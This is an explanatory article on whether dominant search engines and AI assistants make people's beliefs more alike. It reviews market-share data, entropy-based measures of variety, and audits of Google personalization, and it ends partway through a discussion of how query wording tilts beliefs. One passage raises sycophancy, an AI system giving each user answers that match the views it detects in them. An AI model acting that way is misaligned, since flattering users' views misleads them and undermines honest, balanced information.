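# What the evidence on search engines shows about dominant AI models making beliefs more alike

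## What would it mean for a search engine or an AI model to make beliefs more alike?

Belief homogenization is a fall in the variety of beliefs across a population, which is different from a change in the average belief. Suppose half of a group rates a policy at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other half rates it at 80. If a persuasive article moves everybody up by ten points, the average rises but people disagree as much as before. If everybody moves to 50, the average stays the same but the disagreement disappears. Only the second change is homogenization, and a study that reports just the average opinion cannot detect it.

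For most of the past twenty years, the web search engine was the obvious candidate for a technology that makes beliefs more alike, because so many people used the same one. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now answer many of the same questions. There is more research on search engines, and it goes back further, so it is a natural place to look for evidence on how a dominant AI model might affect the range of opinion. How far that evidence applies to language models depends partly on how the two kinds of system work. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages that other people wrote, while a language model writes a single reply.

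### How search engines and language models produce answers

Before anyone types a query, software called a crawler follows links across the web and collects the pages it finds, and the search engine files them in an index. *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), published by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, includes Google's description of its own process. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages. When a query arrives, the engine interprets it, matches it against the index, scores the matching pages on relevance, quality and other factors, and displays them in order. The user then has to choose among the results, which can include publishers who disagree with one another on the same screen, each in their own words.

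A language model has no such index. In training, it processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) states that this objective still dominates the finished model's behaviour, even after later training on human ratings steers the model toward replies people prefer. The model writes its reply one token at a time from the regularities it has learned. Google told the CMA that its models "do not operate as databases or retrieval systems" and that they estimate statistically what a satisfactory response should look like. So when a model replies from training alone, there is no list of source pages for the user to inspect.

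Many assistants can also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents and using them to write the answer. When Google's assistant, Gemini, does this, the model writes a search query, Google Search returns ranked pages, and the model writes its reply with those results and other inputs available. At the time of the CMA's inquiry, Gemini did this for only a minority of prompts. Search ranking can therefore affect AI answers that use retrieval, because the system doesn't fetch pages that rank too low.

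The most widely seen hybrid is the AI Overview, a synthesized answer that Google places on many of its results pages. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customized Gemini model works with Google's existing ranking systems to write the answer, and adds links to supporting pages. One question may set off several searches. In a guide for website owners, Google explains that if a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Google calls this query fan-out and also uses it in AI Mode, a conversational tab within Search.

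In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) describe the change from links to AI Overviews as a move from navigation, in which the user chooses among sources, to synthesis, in which the user reads one answer in one voice. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found Overviews in 7 countries the first year and 229 the second. In the United States, the share of their queries that returned an Overview rose from 42% to 67%. That share can't be applied to all American searches, because their sample relies heavily on collections of real user questions, which trigger Overviews far more often than searches for a particular website do. But Google put the audience for Overviews at more than 2.5 billion people a month in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

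### How many providers people rely on

Google held 89.94% of worldwide search in September 2026 and Microsoft's Bing held 5.29%, according to figures from the analytics firm StatCounter reported in MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). Google's yearly average has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010. Its share in the United States was lower, at 85.39% for the first nine months of 2026. The CMA found that Google's share in Britain was above 90%, and attributed its lasting dominance partly to distribution agreements that put its search engine in front of users. American courts have also examined these agreements.

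These worldwide figures have weaknesses. StatCounter counts visits that reach websites from search engines, so it misses searches that end on the results page. It also gives Baidu, the best-known Chinese engine, a share of only 0.44%, which suggests that it captures little of China's search traffic.

The market for AI assistants is less concentrated than the search market and changes faster. In October 2026, ChatGPT received 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest assistants, Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to estimates by the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb reported in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). ChatGPT's share had been 76.5% in February 2025 and fell as low as 53.7% in May 2026. The leader also varies by country. Gemini was narrowly ahead in Italy in September, and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek took 73.2% of visits to the seven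 in China. The comparison excludes mobile apps, Meta's assistant, the major Chinese-language assistants other than DeepSeek, and AI Overviews, so it doesn't cover all AI use.

ChatGPT's search-like queries have reached roughly one-fifth of Google's query volume, according to Adam Fry of OpenAI. Schwartz (2026), who reported the figure in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found it surprising. A year earlier, the CMA had estimated that queries of every type to all the main assistants together came to between 5% and 10% of Google's volume. The gap between the company's figure and the regulator's does not give a growth rate, because they come from different sources and count different things. The OECD's AI team calculated in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* that monthly visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 18% of the population to 28% between January 2025 and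 January 2026, on average across the countries it studied.

People mostly use AI assistants alongside search engines. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, 2026). Google's chief executive said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Google handles nine-tenths of searches, writes the AI Overviews on its results pages and owns the second most visited assistant.

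Shares this large are why a single system's behavior matters. If Google always puts the same explanation of inflation at the top, most people who look up inflation will see it there, whereas few would if an engine with 1% of searches did the same.

### From a shared provider to a shared belief

A dominant search engine or AI model makes beliefs more alike only if three conditions hold: having few providers leads to similar output, similar output leads to people paying attention to similar things, and that shared attention leads to similar beliefs. Concentration alone is not enough, since one telephone company can carry nearly every conversation in a country without affecting what the callers say.

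Any of these links can fail. A single provider may show different material to different users, so that concentration doesn't make output uniform. Rival firms' models can also give much the same answer because they learned from the same text or fetch pages from the same index. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of how varied the answers are.

People who receive similar output may not pay attention to the same parts of it. Two people with identical results pages may click on different links, and one may read only the headlines. A synthesized answer leaves less room for such differences because there is only one text to read, though a reader can still skip it or ask a follow-up question. Even two people who have read the same text may believe different things afterward, because they trust the source to different degrees or because they started with opinions so far apart that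 the same argument persuades one and irritates the other.

Output is the easiest link to measure. In an audit, a researcher sends controlled queries to a deployed system and compares the answers, which takes far less work than tracking what thousands of users come to believe. But even if the answers are nearly identical, any conclusion about users' beliefs is an inference unless there is also evidence on the later links.

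The chain may also form a feedback loop. Sourati and colleagues argue that people pick up common patterns from a model's output and use them in their own writing and reasoning, and that this writing then becomes training data for the next model. If so, a modest narrowing could grow over time even if no single answer had much effect.

### Two opposite worries

The older worry about search engines was that they would leave people with too little common ground. Eli Pariser, an American political activist, described this worry in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In December 2009, Google had begun personalizing results for all its users, based on who they were or what they had done before. In the spring of 2010, while oil from BP's Deepwater Horizon well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information about the company and the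 other got news. Pariser hypothesized that personalization would come to show users mainly what fitted their existing views, without their having chosen it or being able to see what was missing, and that citizens would then lack the shared facts that democratic argument requires.

The BP searches illustrate the hypothesis but are very weak evidence for it. Two results pages can differ for reasons unrelated to the user's opinions, such as location or random variation in the system, and an anecdote about two people cannot distinguish between these causes.

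The newer worry is the opposite, that AI models will make people think more alike. Sourati and colleagues argue that language models favour common patterns in their training data over rarer ones, and that the same few models now write for hundreds of millions of people. They say the result drifts toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated populations, and that people can then mistake those norms for a neutral standard. Their opinion article draws together many studies, but much of the evidence it cites concerns text that models produce or polish. The claim that human thought will narrow as a result is partly a forecast.

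Under both filter bubbles and homogenization, each user sees a narrow range of material. The two differ in between-user variety, which is how much the material shown differs from one user to another. This variety is high with filter bubbles, because each user gets a different narrow selection, and low with homogenization, because everyone gets the same one. An audit that finds almost no difference between users is therefore evidence against Pariser's hypothesis, but it is also what homogenization would produce, so it doesn't show that public opinion will stay varied.

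A single system could in principle justify both, on different subjects. It might give everyone the same answer about the causes of the First World War, but give each user an answer about abortion that matches the views it detects in them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

### Counting variety

Comparing these cases requires a numerical measure of variety. Counting positions isn't enough, because a count ignores how common each one is. For example, people might disagree about whether a city with high rents should build more homes, cap rents, subsidize tenants, or leave the market alone. If 97% of what people read argues for building and 1% argues for each of the others, the count is still four.

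The effective number corrects for this. Write p for the share of the material that takes a given position. Then:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The expression −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next item drawn from a mix would be. Raising e to that power gives the effective number, which is the number of equally common positions that would have the same entropy. With four equal shares, each p is 0.25 and each p ln p is about −0.347, so the entropy is about 1.386, and e to that power is 4. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the effective number drops to about 2.6, and with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is about 1.2.

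The same formula can be applied to market shares. The six search engines in StatCounter's September figures are equivalent to about 1.5 engines of equal size. The seven assistants in Similarweb's October figures are equivalent to about 3.3, up from 2.4 in February 2025. By this measure, the assistant market is roughly twice as varied as the search market, but the formula counts suppliers as different even if they give similar answers.

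For material shown to users, there are three quantities to keep apart. Within-answer variety is the effective number of positions that one user meets in one results page or one AI answer; for a whole population, one averages the entropy over users, giving each the same weight, and then takes the exponential. Total variety is the effective number in the pool of everything that all the users see. Between-user variety is the ratio of the two, so that:

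total variety = within-answer variety × between-user variety

The entropy of the pool equals the average entropy within users plus a remainder that measures how far each user's mix departs from the pool. Taking exponentials turns this sum into the product form. Between-user variety equals 1 when every user sees the same mix, and 4 when the population is as divided as four equally large audiences who see nothing in common.

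| What users see on city rents | Within-answer | Between-user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all four positions | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Each quarter of users sees a different single position | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone sees the same single position | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is a pure filter bubble and the third is complete homogenization. A researcher who observed only one user could not tell them apart, since in both cases the user sees one position. Measuring total variety alone is not enough either, because it equals 4 in both of the first two rows, although every user has met every argument in the first and nobody has met more than one in the second. In an intermediate case, half the users see the arguments for building and for caps, the other half see the remaining two, and the values are 2 × 2 = 4.

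Aral and colleagues report lower variety in AI results than in traditional ones. If within-answer variety falls when one written answer replaces a page of links, the identity implies that total variety can hold up only if different users start to receive different answers. A model that gave everyone the same single position would move the population from the first row to the third.

These calculations describe what people see. The effective number can also be calculated for what they believe, and the results may differ. Readers in the first row might all find the case for building the most convincing, which would leave one belief where there had been four. Readers in the third row might ignore what they read and go on disagreeing. The number also depends on how the researcher sorts material into positions. Splitting "cap rents" into strict and loose caps can raise the score without changing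 what anyone reads, so scores are comparable only when they are based on the same categories.

### When agreement is a problem

A lower effective number of beliefs can be an improvement. If half of a population thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney and half thinks it is Canberra, a search engine that convinces everyone it is Canberra cuts the effective number of beliefs from 2 to 1 by correcting an error. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder, and that some standardization can reduce these problems.

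Convergence on an error does harm that average accuracy does not measure. Suppose a thousand people each consult a different source, and each source is wrong about one question in ten, independently of the others. On a typical question, about a hundred people are misinformed, and the other nine hundred can correct them. If all thousand instead consult one system with the same error rate, nobody is misinformed on nine questions out of ten, but everybody is misinformed on the tenth, and nobody has a neighbour with a different answer that might prompt them to check.

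Aral and colleagues cite a real mistake that could spread this way. Google's AI results stated that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection, but the study behind the claim had found the higher risk among women who opted out of abortions. A misreading like this in an Overview can reach anyone who asks the question and reads the top of the screen, whereas on an ordinary page of links it reaches only the people who open the page that contains it.

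The hardest cases are contested questions, where a system can narrow opinion without stating anything false. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that even a correct answer may restrict access to knowledge if the model repeats one framing, explanation or way of reasoning where several are valid. If every answer about high rents began with the housing supply, each sentence might be accurate, but readers might still come to see high rents as a question about construction and the security of existing tenants as an afterthought. John Stuart Mill, whom Sourati and colleagues quote, held that knowing a subject requires hearing "what can be said about it by persons of every variety of opinion".

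Google says it designed AI Mode to avoid taking a position on disputed topics, but it also warns that when the vast majority of information on the web represents one view, responses may reflect that imbalance. This is harmless for a fact like the boiling point of water, but the balance of web pages about rent control depends a good deal on who has the time and money to publish.

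## How much do search results differ from one user to the next?

Eli Pariser's two friends searched for "BP" and got different pages, which he attributed to personalization. Testing that explanation requires ruling out other causes of the difference. Several research groups have tried to do this for Google, mostly with political searches, where a filter bubble would do the most harm. They found that two people who type the same words usually get much the same page, and that the differences depend more on location than on who is searching.

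### How an audit separates personalization from noise

A raw difference between two users' search results is not by itself a measure of personalization. Suppose Anna in Boston and Ben in Denver each search for "gun control", and three of their ten links differ. Google may have used what it knows about them, but all three links could differ even if it knew nothing about either person's opinions. Ben may have searched ten minutes later, after new articles had entered the index. The two queries may have gone to different data centers, whose copies of the index do not quite match. Google may have been testing a ranking change on a random group of users that included Anna (an A/B test). One of Ben's links may be a Denver newspaper, shown because of his location.

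Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, worked out a procedure that removes these other causes:

1. The researchers create several Google accounts that are alike except for one trait, such as the owner's stated gender.
2. Every account sends the same query at the same moment, so changes in the index affect all of them equally.
3. All the queries go to a single Google address, from neighboring addresses on one network. This holds the data center and the apparent location constant, unless location is the trait under test.
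4. The accounts wait 11 minutes before the next query, because Google lets one search influence the next. Someone who searched for "test" and then "touring" got results about Turing tests, and shared only about seven results in ten with someone who had searched for "touring" alone. After ten minutes the effect was gone.
5. One account has a twin with identical settings. The twins ought to get identical pages, so any difference between them is noise, and only differences beyond that level count as personalization.

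Several well-known studies did not include twin accounts, so their figures are hard to interpret. If results differ at 8% of positions on the page between twin accounts, and at 9% between a male and a female account, then gender explains about one percentage point of the difference, not all nine.

Auditors also need to measure how much two pages differ. The Jaccard index is the number of links that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. Two ten-link pages that share nine links contain eleven distinct links, so they score 9/11, or 0.82. The index ignores the order of the links, but edit distance accounts for it by counting the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other.

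Some later studies use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the page, where people click most:

rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A(d)

Here A(d) is the fraction of the first d results that the two pages share, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weight falls further down the page. Identical pages score 1. When p is 0.9, two pages that differ only in the order of the first two links score 0.90, and two that differ only in the order of the ninth and tenth score 0.995.

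### Real accounts and invented ones

In the fall of 2012, Hannak and colleagues paid 200 Americans $2 each to run 80 searches while logged in to their own Google accounts. Two fresh accounts with almost no history ran each query at the same time as the participant. The participants' results differed from the fresh accounts' results at more positions than the fresh accounts' differed from each other. The gap averaged 11.7 percentage points, or roughly one position on a page of ten, and the researchers attribute it to personalization.

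That number is too low in one respect and too high in others. Hannak and colleagues call it a lower bound because their searches had to pass through their own server on an unencrypted connection, for which Google switched off some kinds of personalization. But they compared the pages position by position, so two links that swapped places counted as two changed results even though the user still saw both. Much of the difference was also geographical. For example, people who searched for a chain store got branches near their homes. The most personalized queries included "gap", "home depot", "greece" and "human rights", while the least personalized included "what is gout" and "what is lupus", which returned almost the same page for everyone.

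The researchers tested which signals Google was using by creating invented accounts that ran 120 queries a day for a week. Logging in changed the order of the links but not which links appeared. A logged-in user's page had about two changes of order compared with the page of a user whose browser kept no cookies. Location changed both the links and their order. Accounts that appeared to be in different states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 and an average edit distance of 2.12. Hannak and colleagues describe this as about one different result per page, though on pages of exactly ten links, a Jaccard index of 0.91 works out to closer to half a link.

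The browser, the operating system, and the account holder's stated age and gender had no effect beyond noise. Past behavior had no effect either, which surprised the researchers. They had made some accounts act like particular kinds of people for a week. One searched for sites popular with households earning over $150,000, for example, and another for sites popular with households earning under $50,000. Other accounts also clicked on results or browsed the sites directly. On the test queries, all of them kept getting approximately the same pages as an account with no history. However, these accounts had only a week of history, while real users have years. Hannak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect personalization but cannot prove that there is none.

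The differences were mostly in the lower part of the page. In the login and location experiments, the first result changed in 5% of cases and the seventh in 33%. When the first result changed, it had usually swapped places with the second, but in 18% of those cases it disappeared from the page. Politics was the most personalized query category. Some of that may be noise, because political results also changed quickly from day to day, but a low average across shopping, health and gadgets doesn't show that political results, the case that worried Pariser, differ little between users.

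### Where the user is

Location could produce a political bubble indirectly. Neighbors often vote alike, so an engine that favors local sources might show conservative results in a conservative county, even without data on users' politics. In *Location, Location, Location*, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect by feeding false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google. They ran 240 queries from 59 places: the centers of 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts within a single Ohio county. They sent two copies of each query from each place at the same time to measure noise.

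For everyday local needs such as "bank" or "hospital", between 18% and 34% of results varied with location, and the differences grew with distance. For 87 contested topics, including abortion and gay marriage, and for the names of 120 politicians, the differences were barely larger than the noise. Most of the exceptions have ordinary explanations, such as "Bill Johnson" and "Tim Ryan" being names that many people share. Results for a few broad terms, such as "health", "politics" and "republican party", also varied more than the rest.

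Within a single county, some districts got search results that were more like each other's than like those of the other districts. Kliman-Silver and colleagues checked 25 demographic features, including income, education and ethnic composition, but none explained the grouping. Results for coffee shops differed from place to place, while results for abortion were nearly the same.

These researchers count location as a form of personalization, but it is better to separate the two here because everyone in a town gets the same local results, whatever they have read before. Tailoring results to location can make them differ between towns, but it cannot limit each person to their own opinions.

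### Political searches

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) studied real users in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*. In the four weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, 187 participants installed a browser extension that ran political searches in two windows at once, a normal window with the person's cookies and logins and an incognito window without those cookies. Because both windows were on the same computer, differences between their results mainly reflected the information tied to the person's browser, rather than time or location.

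The researchers compared 15,337 pairs of pages and concluded that personalization was "relatively low". Personalization was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google, but this is a relative increase in a small quantity, not the share of results that changed. Over the whole period, Democrats, Republicans and others received similar amounts of personalization. People with a mildly positive or mildly negative opinion of Trump received more than people with stronger views. That last finding calls for some caution because the statistical test treats each page as a separate observation, although the pages came from only 187 people.

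Robertson and colleagues used one incognito window per search rather than two, so they could not measure how much results differ by chance, and part of the low figure may be noise. An incognito window also does not hide the computer's internet address. If Google had inferred something about a household from its connection, both the regular and incognito windows would have shown the effect, and the comparison would have missed it.

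This evidence also doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans saw the same results. Equal amounts of personalization could have moved the two groups' results in opposite directions. Finding out requires comparing users' results with one another.

Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, compared users' Google results for the German federal election of September 2017. More than 1,500 volunteers used a browser plug-in that searched for seven parties and nine leading politicians several times a day and sent the results to the researchers. When two volunteers searched for a politician at the same time, they shared an average of 7.2 to 8.1 out of about nine links, depending on the politician. For eight of the nine politicians, a quarter to almost half of all pairs of volunteers received exactly the same set of links, though seldom in the same order.

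Search results for the parties looked more fragmented, with two to almost four links that a pair of users did not share. Much of this was again due to geography, since German parties have hundreds of local branches with their own websites. When the researchers removed the plainly regional sites, the difference fell from 3.1 links to 1.0 for the Greens and to below two for most parties. The Bavarian CSU was the exception, at 3.4.

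Krafft and colleagues call the unshared links the "scope for personalization", meaning an upper limit on it. Their study had no twin accounts to separate personalization from noise, and some noise was certainly present. One volunteer who searched for the same politician at midnight and at four in the morning got a block of news stories only the first time. The most unusual pages mostly had to do with language. For example, a volunteer in France who searched for the party AfD also got French organizations with the same initials. The volunteers were self-selected, many of them through the news site Spiegel Online, so they do not represent German voters, but it is hard to see why that would make Google treat them more alike.

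*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022) is the most direct test of whether Google shows partisans results that suit their politics. It used 150 bots to simulate users in 25 American cities from October 2020 to February 2021. A third of the bots behaved like Democrats, a third like Republicans, and the rest had no political leaning. Each partisan bot visited three to five partisan websites a day, ran searches typical of its side, and always clicked on the first result. Every day, all the bots also entered the same queries about the election.

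The bots' pages differed more than one would expect from the earlier audits. The average Jaccard index was 0.58, meaning that two bots shared about six websites out of eight. Google also favored sites that a bot had already visited. According to estimates in the study's supplement, about 40 visits to familiar sites added one more of them to the page.

The political slant of the pages, however, did not follow the politics of the bots. Matter and colleagues scored each page from −100 for the most liberal to 100 for the most conservative. Compared with a bot that had no politics, a Democratic history moved the score for unfamiliar websites by −0.16 and a Republican history by −0.18. Both shifts are tiny and in the liberal direction, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The city made more difference, as pages in Republican cities scored about 1.2 points to the right of pages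 in Democratic ones, mainly because of local news sites.

Familiar sites could rise without changing the slant because the ones that rose were popular and fairly centrist. The most partisan sites rank so low for a query like "electoral vote" that a small boost does not bring them onto the first page.

The 0.58 figure is a raw difference, like Anna and Ben's, because no two bots were identical. Timing does not seem to be the main cause, since even searches less than a minute apart had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.61. The finding on slant is more reliable, because random noise should affect Democratic and Republican bots alike and average out over about 25,000 pages. Matter and colleagues worry that people in liberal or conservative cities may see few websites that contradict them, but a gap of 1.2 points on a 200-point scale is weak evidence for that. Their scoring pulls pages toward the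 center, because it counts a website as neutral on any of the five slant indices that omit it, but the gap is about the same on the single index that covers 78% of the websites.

### The evidence on the other side

Two studies appear to contradict these findings. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Exposing Inconsistent Web Search Results with Bobble*, offered people a browser extension that repeated their Google searches from computers around the world. Of 76,307 searches made in 2012, 98% returned a different set of results from at least one of those computers.

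The way the 98% was calculated explains most of the conflict. The figure includes every search for which even one results page anywhere in the world differed, and a page fetched in another country will nearly always differ in some way.

Xing and colleagues also compared each user's page with one that an anonymous browser fetched from within 50 kilometers, and 28.6% of the results had changed, more than twice Hannak and colleagues' figure. They suggest this is because their users typed their own queries, which tend to relate to things they have searched for before, whereas Hannak and colleagues gave everyone the same list. If so, audits with fixed queries understate the personalization people normally experience.

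The 28.6% figure may be too high. The anonymous browsers took queries from a waiting list, so they did not search at the same instant, and the researchers do not report subtracting any noise from the figure. But their own checks found little noise. When one machine ran the same search twice in a row, only about 1% of search terms gave different results.

The true figure for everyday searching was probably above 11.7%. Hannak and colleagues waited 11 minutes between queries to remove the influence of the previous one, which affects real users whenever they make several searches in a row. But that influence depends on the topic of the last search rather than the user's convictions, so it is quite different from what Pariser feared. In their example, a search for "hawaii" followed by one for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up a page about whether the chain has a store in Hawaii.

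DuckDuckGo's *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* (2018) attracted more public attention. DuckDuckGo is a rival search engine that does not personalize results, and Hannak and colleagues noted in 2013 that concern about filter bubbles was already driving people to such engines. The company therefore had a commercial interest in finding a bubble, which is a reason to examine the study's design closely but not, in itself, a reason to reject the result.

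DuckDuckGo asked 87 American volunteers to search Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", all starting at 9 p.m. Eastern time on June 24, 2018. They searched first in private browsing mode while logged out, and then normally. In private mode, 68% of the 76 people on desktop computers saw a page of results for "gun control" that nobody else saw. The share was 57% for "immigration" and 92% for "vaccinations". DuckDuckGo concluded that Google was putting people in bubbles and that private browsing offered almost no protection.

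The design cannot support that conclusion because it has no twins. DuckDuckGo argued that A/B testing would leave most people with the same page and a few with slight variations. This is true if Google runs one small test at a time, but not if it varies many things at once. Suppose a coin toss decides each of ten details of the page, such as which of two videos comes first. There are then 1,024 possible pages, and about 93% of 76 people would see a page that nobody else in the group saw, even without personalization.

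DuckDuckGo's study only partly controlled for time and location. The volunteers started together, but nothing kept their six searches synchronized after that. DuckDuckGo sensibly replaced links to local websites with a placeholder, but this does not correct for any effect that location or the choice of data center has on the order of the national links.

The volunteers' data in fact suggest that personal information did rather little. DuckDuckGo counted the edits that separate one list of websites from another:

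| Query | Same person, normal and private mode | Two random people, both in private mode |
|---|---|---|
| gun control | 1.03 | 2.89 |
| immigration | 1.38 | 3.28 |
| vaccinations | 2.23 | 4.97 |

DuckDuckGo took this to mean that Google recognizes people even in private mode. Another explanation is that people differ in ways private mode doesn't change, such as their town, their device and the data center that handles their search. Switching off a person's cookies and login changed the page by only one or two edits, which fits what Robertson and colleagues found with their paired windows. Across all 76 people in private mode, the ordinary links for "gun control" led to only 19 different websites. DuckDuckGo also did not report whether gun owners got different pages from supporters of gun control. Without that comparison, even a large amount of personalization would not show that there was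 a filter bubble.

In Southern's *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"*, a Google spokesperson said DuckDuckGo's study was based on the false assumption that any difference in results comes from personalization, and had not effectively controlled for time and location. Danny Sullivan, who speaks for Google on search, called it a "myth" that people get significantly different results for the same query, and said Google personalizes only lightly.

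Google has its own commercial interest in this dispute, but the independent audits mostly support its claim that it personalizes results only lightly. However, Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'* (2018) points out that Google does not count localization as personalization. Google's claim therefore leaves out the largest single cause of differences between users.

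### What people have in common

The audit results can also be expressed as between-user variety. For two users whose pages have the same number of equally weighted links, the entropy formula reduces to 2 raised to the power u, where u is the share of links on one user's page that the other user did not get. Between-user variety runs from 1, when the pages have identical links, to 2, when they have none in common.

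| Comparison | Links that a pair does not share | Between-user variety |
|---|---|---|
| Hannak and colleagues, different US states | about 0.5 of 10 | 1.03 |
| Krafft and colleagues, politicians | 1.1 to 1.9 of 9 | 1.08 to 1.15 |
| Matter and colleagues, election queries | about 2 of 8 | 1.20 |
| Krafft and colleagues, parties | 2.0 to 3.7 of 8 or 9 | 1.17 to 1.33 |

These values are approximate, and Matter and colleagues count websites while the others count individual links. The values probably overstate how much users' results differ, because none is corrected for noise and every rank is weighted equally, even though result pages tend to agree most at the top. Two different links also count as different material even when both carry the same agency report.

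The searches behind these figures date from 2012 to early 2021. The studies used different methods in two countries and agree fairly well, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one design. They cannot show that Google's ranked links are still as uniform in 2026, because Google changes its ranking constantly. A modest effect like the preference for previously visited sites could have grown or disappeared since.

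For the period they cover, the audits give little support to the idea that Google puts its users in filter bubbles, at least when people enter the same query. People can still end up with different information because they choose their own queries and links, and a chatbot that remembers its user may behave quite differently from a search engine. But if between-user variety is close to 1, the total variety that reaches everyone who asks a given question is not much greater than the variety on a single results page. That page matters a great deal because nine-tenths of searches go through Google. For example, if Google drops a website from its first page of results on abortion, both liberals and conservatives stop seeing it there.

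## Why do people who get similar search results still reach different beliefs?

The audits of Google compared what different people see when they enter the same words, but people normally choose their own. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for the heart may type "coffee heart damage", while a neighbor who drinks six cups a day types "coffee health benefits". Even if both typed "coffee", they could open different links. People can therefore sort themselves by the words they search for or the links they open, even if the search engine treats every user identically.

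### What Google shows people and what they visit

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, recorded the results Google showed volunteers and the websites they visited, using a browser extension the volunteers installed during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The final data set contained 102,114 sets of results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020 (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*).

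Robertson and colleagues separated three stages. Exposure covers the links on the results page. A follow is a visit to one of those links within a minute of seeing it. Overall engagement covers all of a person's browsing, including sites they reached by typing the address. The researchers scored each news site from −1 for the left to 1 for the right, so the partisan gap is how much further right the average score was for Republicans than for Democrats. The study's preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), gives these gaps:

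| Stage | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The exposure gap is 2% to 3% of the length of the scale. The gap in the links people followed was 1.7 times as large in 2018 and 2.6 times as large in 2020, so people leaned toward their own side when choosing among the results. These volunteers wrote their own queries, which answers the objection that the fixed lists of queries in earlier audits understate what people normally experience. Their wording and any personalization by Google together produced only a small gap, and the wording explained most of it.

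The gap in overall engagement shows that people's news reading was generally more partisan than what Google showed them. It does not measure their choices on the results page, since much of that browsing had nothing to do with search. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly suggests that Google Search makes news sites' audiences slightly more politically mixed. On a left-right scale from 0 to 10, the variance in the politics of a site's visitors averaged 3.59 for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for visits without it.

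Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites, so they could not detect when a Democrat and a Republican chose different articles from the same newspaper. They also recorded browsing only on desktop computers, and only by people who agreed to it. Website visits don't show what people believe, so to find out whether self-sorting affects beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they think before and after they search.

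### How a belief gets into the query

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. The researchers registered their plans for 14 of the studies before collecting the data. The narrow search effect occurs because people tend to phrase a query in the direction of what they already believe, and the search engine returns the pages most relevant to those words. The results then lean the same way as the query, even if the engine has no data about the user.

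Between the 2020 presidential election and Joe Biden's inauguration, the higher a state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than the same phrases with Biden's name (a correlation of 0.53). State data can't show who typed what, so the researchers then asked individuals.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, gas prices and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. People's beliefs correlated with the lean of their search terms on all six topics, but only weakly (0.13 to 0.24), so prior belief accounted for about 2% to 6% of the variation in lean. Most terms did not lean at all, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus.

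The correlation was higher, at 0.34, in another study, where 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the correlation. If the participants answered honestly, the tilt in how people ask questions is mostly unintentional.

A rough calculation shows how much variety between users this could create. A quarter of the caffeine search terms leaned toward one side. Suppose half of those leaned toward benefits and half toward risks, and each returned only results for its own side, while all other terms returned equal amounts of both. Within-answer variety would then be about 1.68 and total variety 2, so between-user variety would be about 1.19 (2 / 1.68), similar to the figure for the 2020 election bots. The real figure is probably lower, because a search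 for benefits usually turns up some risks.

### What a leaning query does to beliefs

To isolate the effect of search results, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to enter one of two opposite terms into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six topics, with differences ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

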